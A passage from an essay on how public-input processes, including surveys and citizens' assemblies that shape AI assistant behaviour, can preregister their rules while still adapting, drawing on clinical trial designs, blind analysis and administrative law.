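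The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses has good reason to distrust his later judgment, because he knows the song will make him irrational. Citizens who want to change a constitutional rule are not irrational in this way. They disagree in good faith, and may have thought about the rule longer than the people who wrote it. Waldron imagines a woman who settles her religious doubts and gives a friend the key to her library so that she can't reread the opposing arguments. When the doubts return, she asks for the key back. A friend who refuses is taking one side in her argument with herself, not protecting her from irrationality.

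Waldron was writing about courts that overrule elected legislatures, a much more serious matter than a survey plan that lasts a few months, but his argument applies well to an assembly. The Irish members knew far more about abortion law in April than they had in November. A ballot fixed in November would have let less informed people bind better informed ones, the reverse of Ulysses' situation.

The staff of a public-input process are more like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, because they can predict that seeing the votes will bias their choice of cutoff or grouping. The same registration can therefore be sensible self-restraint when it fixes the rules for counting votes and an imposition on the participants when it fixes the list of options.

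Participants sometimes also need protection from the temptation to reopen a decision after seeing the result. Thirteen Irish members wanted to know whether the second ballot would have gone differently if Laffoy had put less emphasis, just before the vote, on a barrister's paper about the uncertain effects of deleting the article. Other members objected angrily to what they saw as lobbying. The result would have been reversed if only six people had switched sides. If an assembly reruns a close vote whenever the losing side complains about the briefing, it may never finish, and the most persistent people will have an advantage.

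### Who has the freedom to change things?

Supporters of registration can reply that participants seldom had the freedom it removes, since the organizer usually makes any changes to an open design.

The cases above partly support this. In an arts funding process in the Swiss city of Winterthur, participants controlled part of the counting. Yang and Bachmann describe how 37 randomly selected residents agreed on their goals and criteria before inviting proposals. At the final meeting in 2024, the group decided to distribute half of the money by a voting formula and the rest by discussion. Eighteen projects received money through the formula and 17 through discussion.

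| Process | What participants could change | What others controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly | Wording and options on the ballot | The chair decided which changes reached a vote |
| British Columbia's assembly | The whole proposal, within the mandate | The government set the mandate |
| Deliberative poll | Questions to the experts | Organizers wrote the questionnaire |
| Winterthur | Goals, criteria and the formula's share of the money | The organizers chose the formula |
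| New York wiki survey | New ideas | The mayor's office approved them |
| Anthropic's public constitution | New statements | Organizers rejected, merged and reworded statements and set the cutoff |

The reply is strongest for the Anthropic project. Participants had no say in the cutoff, the merging or the rewording, so a registered rule for any of these would have taken nothing away from them. The same is true of the many Polis conversations in which organizers added statements after voting started. In both cases, the organizer could have given up some discretion without taking away participants' right to contribute.

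The reply is only partly right about Ireland. Members rewrote the ballot, which they couldn't have done if it had been fixed. But the chair decided which proposals they could vote on, and she and her advisers decided how to explain the legal risks. Members could see this and complain about it partly because the outline had described the procedure in advance and the sessions were public.

The reply doesn't hold for Winterthur. Participants there could try different budgets on a screen and see which projects each would fund. If staff had done this in private, they would clearly have been choosing a method to get a result. When participants do it together in the open, they are making the decision they came to make. This could still be unfair to a minority among them, but no organizer was quietly replacing the group's judgment with its own.

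### Which kinds of input can be fixed early?

A survey that asks people to rank set responses would lose little if its design were fixed in advance. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey neither deliberated as a group nor added responses of their own, so they would have had just as much freedom if OpenAI had published the prompts, responses and method of analysis beforehand. Such a survey can omit a response that people would have preferred, but the format has that weakness with or without preregistration. Surveys that measure whether opinions change even benefit from a fixed design, because comparing earlier and later opinions depends on it.

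Processes in which people add statements and vote on them can be only partly fixed in advance. The list of statements has to stay open, but the organizer can set the moderation rules and the scoring formula before the first statement arrives without silencing anyone.

A fixed design does the most damage when participants are drafting principles, because people often discover what a sentence means by arguing about it. The Irish members changed "woman" to "pregnant woman" only after somebody noticed what the shorter phrase might allow. A principle such as "the AI should respect the user's choices" would probably need similar revision once participants discussed users who are children or who want to harm themselves. Participants need to be able to add exceptions, split a principle in two or decide that it addresses the wrong question.

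The same applies to broader policy questions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. An organizer could preregister a ballot with five possible speeds. But after hearing the evidence, members might decide that the right pace depends on what a system can do or who is allowed to inspect it, and they could not express that by choosing one of the five speeds.

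## Can a process commit in advance and still adapt?

An organizer can leave a ballot open to change and still register in advance how it may change, who may change it and what those people may know when they do. Researchers, regulators and courts have developed several such arrangements, each of which gives up some protection against steering in exchange for some freedom to adapt.

Suppose 1,000 people are judging how an AI assistant should respond when a user asks for its opinion on a contested political issue. Each person marks four approaches as acceptable or unacceptable. After 500 people have voted, some suggest a fifth approach in their comments, in which the assistant asks what the user values and then explains which position fits. Staff can see that their preferred approach is narrowly ahead, so they have a motive to call the suggestion off topic. If their favorite were far behind,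 they might welcome the suggestion as a second chance.

### Rules for changing the rules

Medicine has the most developed rules for changing a study while it runs. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on an interim analysis, which is a look at the results before the trial ends. The protocol must describe the possible changes before the trial starts.

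STAMPEDE, a trial in men with high-risk prostate cancer that began recruiting in 2005, shows how an interim rule works. Royston, Barthel and colleagues (2011), in *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines*, trace this kind of rule to a 2003 proposal under which only treatments with a predefined advantage over the control go on to the next stage. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* describes STAMPEDE's version, which started with five experimental treatments and a control:

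1. At each of three interim stages, researchers compared how long patients went without their treatment failing, which they could measure sooner than how long patients lived.
2. If a treatment did not do well enough against the control, the trial could stop recruiting patients to it.
3. The remaining treatments went on to a final comparison of overall survival, planned for when 401 patients in the control group had died. The trial had a 90% chance of detecting a treatment that cut the death rate by a quarter.

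Passing an interim stage kept a treatment in the running but did not count as evidence that it worked.

*Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) reports that STAMPEDE also added new treatments while it was running. The team stopped recruiting to the groups taking celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, and in 2011 added abiraterone, which blocks the production of male hormones. Abiraterone was later found to extend patients' lives, so one of the trial's most valuable results came from a treatment that wasn't on the original list.

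For the political question, an organizer could register this rule: "If at least 25 of the first 500 voters describe the same missing approach, two moderators who cannot see the votes put it into one sentence, and the other 500 people judge five approaches." Vaccaro's template allows similar rules for experiments on language models, such as switching to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

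The organizer also needs a fair way to score an option that is added late. Suppose 62% of the first 500 voters accept the leading approach but only 55% of the last 500 do, because a reminder brought in a different mix of people. The leading approach then scores 58.5% overall. The new approach, which only the last 500 could judge, gets 57%, so it ranks lower even though more of the people who judged both accept it. To deal with this problem, STAMPEDE compares each added treatment only with control patients who joined during the same period, and an organizer could register the same rule.

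Staff who see votes early can steer the result by choosing when to stop. If the public is evenly divided between two approaches, and staff check the count after every 200 votes, up to 1,000, and stop the first time their favorite is ahead, it wins about 75% of the time instead of 50%. ICH wants trial sponsors to specify in advance the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of change, the anticipated rule for making it and the method of final analysis. It warns that changing a trial's size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the rate of false positives if the final analysis ignores the change.

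ICH also recommends that only an independent committee and its statisticians see interim results for each treatment, because staff who know the results may recruit or assess patients differently without noticing. Even a planned change can reveal results, since anyone who knows the rule and sees the new sample size can infer the interim estimate. One of ICH's remedies is to keep details of the rule in a confidential appendix, but that would suit a public-input process badly because participants and critics need to see the rule. An organizer can instead choose a trigger that reveals little about the results, such as the number of people asking for a fifth approach, which doesn't show which of the other four is ahead.

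It is harder to decide whether the rule should be binding. ICH generally prefers statistical methods that stay valid when the committee departs from the anticipated rule. The committee might do so if, for instance, two doses work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A public-input process has no comparable method for keeping its results valid after a departure, so a flexible rule gives discretion back to whoever applies it. I think that is acceptable if an outside committee applies the rule, but not if the developer does.

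E20 was still a draft in June 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists only one guideline that the council finalized at its meeting that month, an annex on good clinical practice. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies object to one of E20's main demands, that sponsors justify choosing an adaptive design, because they think this takes more effort than justifying an ordinary one. For public input, it seems better to require a justification for fixed designs instead, so an organizer who offers no way to add an option should explain why.

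If-then rules work only for situations that somebody foresaw. An organizer can expect participants to request another approach, but may not expect them to want a different rule for each political issue. E20 does not cover unplanned changes either. Thresholds also encourage campaigns, since an advocacy group could easily send 25 people to an open website but would struggle to get 25 into a random sample.

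### One stage at a time

An organizer who can't foresee the surprises can register one stage, study what comes in, and register the next stage before collecting anything more. In the example, staff would close the vote at 500 people, publish the results, register a new plan with five approaches, and put those approaches to 500 new people. Psychologists already have a way to record successive versions of a plan. *Update your preregistration*, a guide for users of the repository PsychArchives, explains that researchers who have not yet had access to their data can file a new version with its own date, and the old one stays on record.

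Fresh votes also correct for luck. If four approaches each have 50% support and a separate group of 100 people judges each one, the highest of the four scores will be about 55% on average, purely by chance. ICH warns of the same bias in trials that pick the treatment with the largest interim effect, and notes that it remains even if the interim measure differs from the final one. If an organizer uses first-stage votes to choose the finalists and then counts them again in the final score, that score will still be somewhat inflated, but counting only second-stage votes removes the bias.

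The drawback is that staff write the second plan already knowing what 500 people think, which is a better forecast of public opinion than any simulation. Staff who have learned which phrases people dislike could reword the approach they favor, register the new wording and still follow the plan perfectly.

Some limits would help. The organizer could publish the first-stage votes along with the second plan, so that critics know as much as staff do. It could also change only what the first-stage results justified changing. The original registration should also cap the number of stages, because staff could otherwise keep finding reasons to add another until they liked the result.

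Ireland's abortion ballot came close to this arrangement, because the chair and her advisers drafted it after the members had spent four weekends learning about and discussing the issue, but before any binding vote. They therefore wrote the options without knowing the vote count. A survey that collects votes from the first day can't separate learning from voting as clearly.

### Letting one group write and another decide

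An organizer could instead split the participants by lottery at the start. With 1,000 people, 300 might discuss the question and shape the options, and the other 700 would vote on the finished list. The margin of error for a proportion p among n people is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a 50% result, it is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 voters and 3.7 with 700. Few decisions should depend on that difference.

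Dividing the participants may harm the list of options more than the precision of the vote. If one person in 200 would think to mention accessibility for disabled users, the chance that at least one person raises it is 99% among 1,000 people but 78% among 300. An organizer can reduce this loss by asking all 1,000 for ideas before dividing them, as long as nobody votes until after the division.

Splitting the participants gives the drafting group a lot of freedom. The 300 can reject the question, rewrite every option and argue about wording for days, and none of this uses the votes of the 700. But assigning people by lottery makes the two groups similar, so a vote among the 300 would predict the final result to within about seven points. Staff who saw that vote would have the same advantage as staff between two registered stages. It is therefore safer for the 300 to discuss and draft without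 a recorded vote, or for staff not to see the vote if there is one.

The 700 have also missed the discussion. Someone who has spent two days on the subject may see why an assistant should ask about a user's values before answering, but the idea may seem intrusive to someone who reads about it in a single sentence. The organizer can send the 700 a summary of the arguments, but whoever writes the summary gains influence over the vote.

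Austria combined a large and a small group differently in 2022. Gelauff describes a national climate assembly that met over six weekends while five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants in total, gave it input. In that design, the people who deliberate also make the recommendations, but a small assembly measures the wider public's opinion less precisely than a large vote would.

This arrangement can easily accommodate a fifth approach requested by the drafting group. If the 700 request one, the list is already closed, and the organizer can only publish the request and suggest that the next process consider it.

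### Hiding the votes from the people who edit

Physicists can adjust an analysis without knowing which answer the adjustment favors. In 2021, a team at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, announced a measurement of how muons, heavy relatives of the electron, behave in a magnetic field. People outside the team had set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, so the team could correct errors for years without knowing whether its result agreed with theory. The team learned the frequency only after agreeing that the analysis was finished. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), in *Blind analysis*, recommend similar methods for other sciences, such as keeping labels scrambled or random noise in the data until the analysis is complete.

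A public-input process could divide the work similarly. Moderators and editors would read the statements without seeing the votes, and analysts would see the votes with code numbers in place of the statements. An analyst could then discover that 40 accounts had agreed with everything, or that one opinion group contained only six people, and correct the problem without knowing whether the correction would help a statement about privacy. When a trial's size depends on how much patients' results vary, ICH recommends that the sponsor estimate the variation from pooled data that don't show who received which treatment. An organizer could likewise extend the vote because too few people had judged each statement, without looking at how they had voted.

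This protects decisions about counting well, but decisions about content less well. A moderator who dislikes the fifth approach can call it a duplicate without seeing any votes, and moderators can often guess what will be popular. Code numbers work better for 275 statements than for four approaches, since an analyst who knows the subject could probably tell the four apart by their scores. The scheme also needs enough staff to keep the two roles separate, which a small institute may not have.

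The organizer should also decide in advance what to do if someone finds a mistake after the labels come off. At that point everyone knows which option a correction would help, so the organizer should record both the original result and the corrected one in the log.

### Dated amendments, and when they are justified

Blinding and if-then rules suit quantitative studies better than interview studies, where the questions often change as researchers learn what matters. *Preregistering Qualitative Research* (Haven, Errington and colleagues, 2020) presents a 13-item registration form for such studies, developed by asking 48 researchers what it should contain. In these studies, the registered plan is a starting point, and researchers record later changes with dates and reasons.

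An organizer who used this method could add the fifth approach on the day people asked for it. The amendment would give the reason, name the person who approved it and attach the votes cast so far. An amendment can cover any surprise, including one that makes the original question look wrong. But this method prevents only secret changes, and competent staff can find a respectable reason for almost any change. The record may also be incomplete, since *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting changes to preregistered plans in psychology, finds that most deviations go unreported or are reported unsystematically. To avoid relying on memory, an organizer could use software that blocks changes to a live ballot until someone enters a reason.

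In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniel Lakens offers a way to judge reasons for deviating from a preregistered plan. He argues that researchers should not treat every deviation as a problem, and describes five occasions for it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Occasion | What it might look like in a public-input process |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The voting site fails and loses a day of votes |
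| Error in the plan | The script counts "agree" as "disagree" |
| Missing information | The plan has no rule for people who vote twice |
| An untested assumption fails | The formula assumes that people judge most statements, but they judge only a few |
| A background hypothesis proves false | Staff took "unsure" to mean undecided, but many people meant a polite no |

Lakens judges a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A test is severe if it would probably expose a false claim. A deviation can lower severity, raise it, or make a conclusion more valid. Most public-input processes don't test a claim in this way, but an organizer can still ask whether staff with the opposite preferences would have made the same change. Such staff would certainly have fixed the reversed script, but they might not have reinterpreted "unsure", which decided which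 approach won in the earlier hypothetical registration.

Rubin (2025) objects that once a plan allows deviations that depend on the data, nobody knows the error rate of the whole procedure, so registering the plan does not make the procedure's severity easier to judge. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, sides with Lakens on preregistration but adds that some searches through the data still produce severe tests. Rubin's objection seems right about error rates. It matters less for an organizer who claims no error rate and publishes the result with and without the amendment, because readers can see how much the amendment changed the result.

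Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, economists who run field experiments, defend flexibility more broadly (*In Praise of Moderation*, 2020). They argue that filling in a registry's basic fields usually secures the main benefits of a plan. If journals expected detailed plans and strict adherence to them, some experiments would never take place, and researchers might not explore or report unexpected findings. Fully detailed plans are also hard to write, because covering every combination of just ten yes-or-no surprises would mean planning for 1,024 situations.

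However, Banerjee and colleagues accept that more detail may be warranted when someone involved has a vested interest in the result, as developers and the institutes they hire usually do. The economists' argument is therefore a good reason not to try to foresee everything, but a weak reason to leave the cutoff or the merging rule undecided.

They also suggest publishing a short report, separate from the main paper, that gives the results of the registered plan as far as possible. An organizer could likewise publish one document reporting how the four original approaches scored under the registered rule, and another making the recommendation. The recommendation could include the fifth approach as long as the document explained the departure from the plan.

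### Changes that only participants can authorize

Amendments let the organizer decide what to change, but the registration could give that decision to the participants. In the Irish assembly, members voted on changes to the ballot, but the chair chose which changes they could vote on. A stricter rule would let staff draft a change but not adopt or block one. It might require a fifth of participants to add an option, a majority to reword one, and two-thirds to remove one. The low threshold for additions would prevent a bare majority that liked the existing list from keeping other options off it.

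Participants can steer a result too, so they shouldn't see a running tally while they decide what goes on the ballot. Anyone whose favorite is ahead would have a reason to keep a strong rival off the ballot.

The harm a late addition can do also depends on the voting rule. If each of 100 people picks one approach, one might win by 55 votes to 45. Adding a similar approach could split the 55 votes into 30 and 25, and the approach with 45 would win. When people mark each approach as acceptable or unacceptable, a new approach doesn't have to take support from the others. Group-aware consensus also scores each statement separately, although votes on a new statement can change how the software divides people into groups. An organizer who wants participants to control the list should therefore register a voting rule under which late additions do little harm.

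This arrangement needs participants who are still present. An assembly that meets for several weekends can approve adding a fifth approach on Saturday and vote on it on Sunday. In an online survey, the first 500 people will have left by the time an approach is added. The organizer could invite them back, but those who returned would probably care more about the subject than those who did not.

Participants also depend on the organizer for information. Staff who can no longer refuse an option can still warn that it would be impractical, and participants may have no way to check. The registration could allow whoever proposed the option to call their own expert.

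### How far may a change go?

None of these arrangements settles how different the final ballot may be from the one people agreed to consider. US administrative law has a test for a similar problem. Before a federal agency issues a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments. It can then revise the text, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. They usually ask whether interested people should have anticipated the change and so had a reason to comment.

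In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), a federal appeals court ordered the Department of Agriculture to reopen a comment period because the department had changed its proposal too much after the public commented. The department had proposed new rules on the foods that a nutrition program for low-income mothers and young children would cover. The proposal discussed sugar in foods such as cereal but left flavored milk on the list. Seventy-eight commenters asked the department to remove flavored milk, and it did. The court found that chocolate makers had had no warning that flavored milk might be removed.

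An agency can nevertheless reverse itself completely. The Labor Department proposed federal wage protections for home-care workers employed by outside companies, then decided against them. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court accepted the reversal because the proposal had shown that the question was open, so people could foresee either answer.

By this test, the size of a change matters less than whether people had fair warning of it. A fifth way of responding to political questions would probably pass, since the survey asked how the assistant should respond. A rule about whether the assistant may remember a user's politics would probably fail, even if many participants asked for it. As in the chocolate case, a request from some members of the public does not give notice to the rest. The organizer would have to hold another round of input on the new subject.

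An organizer might try to evade the test by describing the subject so broadly that any result would follow from it. A federal appeals court limited this tactic for agencies in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), ruling that a notice must describe the range of alternatives with reasonable specificity. But judges can overturn an agency's rules, and organizers face no such review. The nearest substitute is an outside checker who applies the test, with a few registered examples of acceptable and unacceptable changes.

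### Choosing a combination

Most of these arrangements can work together. For the survey in the example, I would register an if-then rule for adding options, hide the votes from the moderators who apply it, and compare the fifth approach with the others only among people who judged all five. Under the rule, if 25 people ask for the fifth approach, it goes on the ballot even though staff would prefer otherwise. If the change turns out to matter a great deal, a second stage with new participants is worth running.

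An assembly should let its members decide and use the outgrowth test to tell them when a change needs a new round of evidence. Either kind of process should keep a dated log, which takes little effort and gives outsiders something to check.

| Arrangement | Freedom it keeps | Protection it gives up | What happens to the fifth approach | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | Changes that someone foresaw | Little if the rule binds, more if it is flexible | Joins the ballot if enough people ask | Unforeseen requests and organized campaigns |
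| Staged registration | Any change between stages | Staff know the earlier votes when they write the next plan | Goes to new voters in the next stage | Cost, and the temptation to add stages |
| Split participants | Free drafting by one group | Staff may be able to predict the second group's vote | Joins the ballot only if the drafting group raises it | Voters have missed the discussion |
| Blind curation | Repairs and editing without knowledge of who gains | Little on counting, more on content | Moderators rule on it without seeing votes | Staff can guess what is popular and still favor their own views |
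| Dated amendments | Any change at any time | Staff can choose with the votes in view | Staff may add it and must give a reason | Plausible excuses and missing entries |
| Participant authorization | Any change that participants approve | Majorities can steer the ballot | Joins the ballot if enough participants agree | People who vote once and leave |
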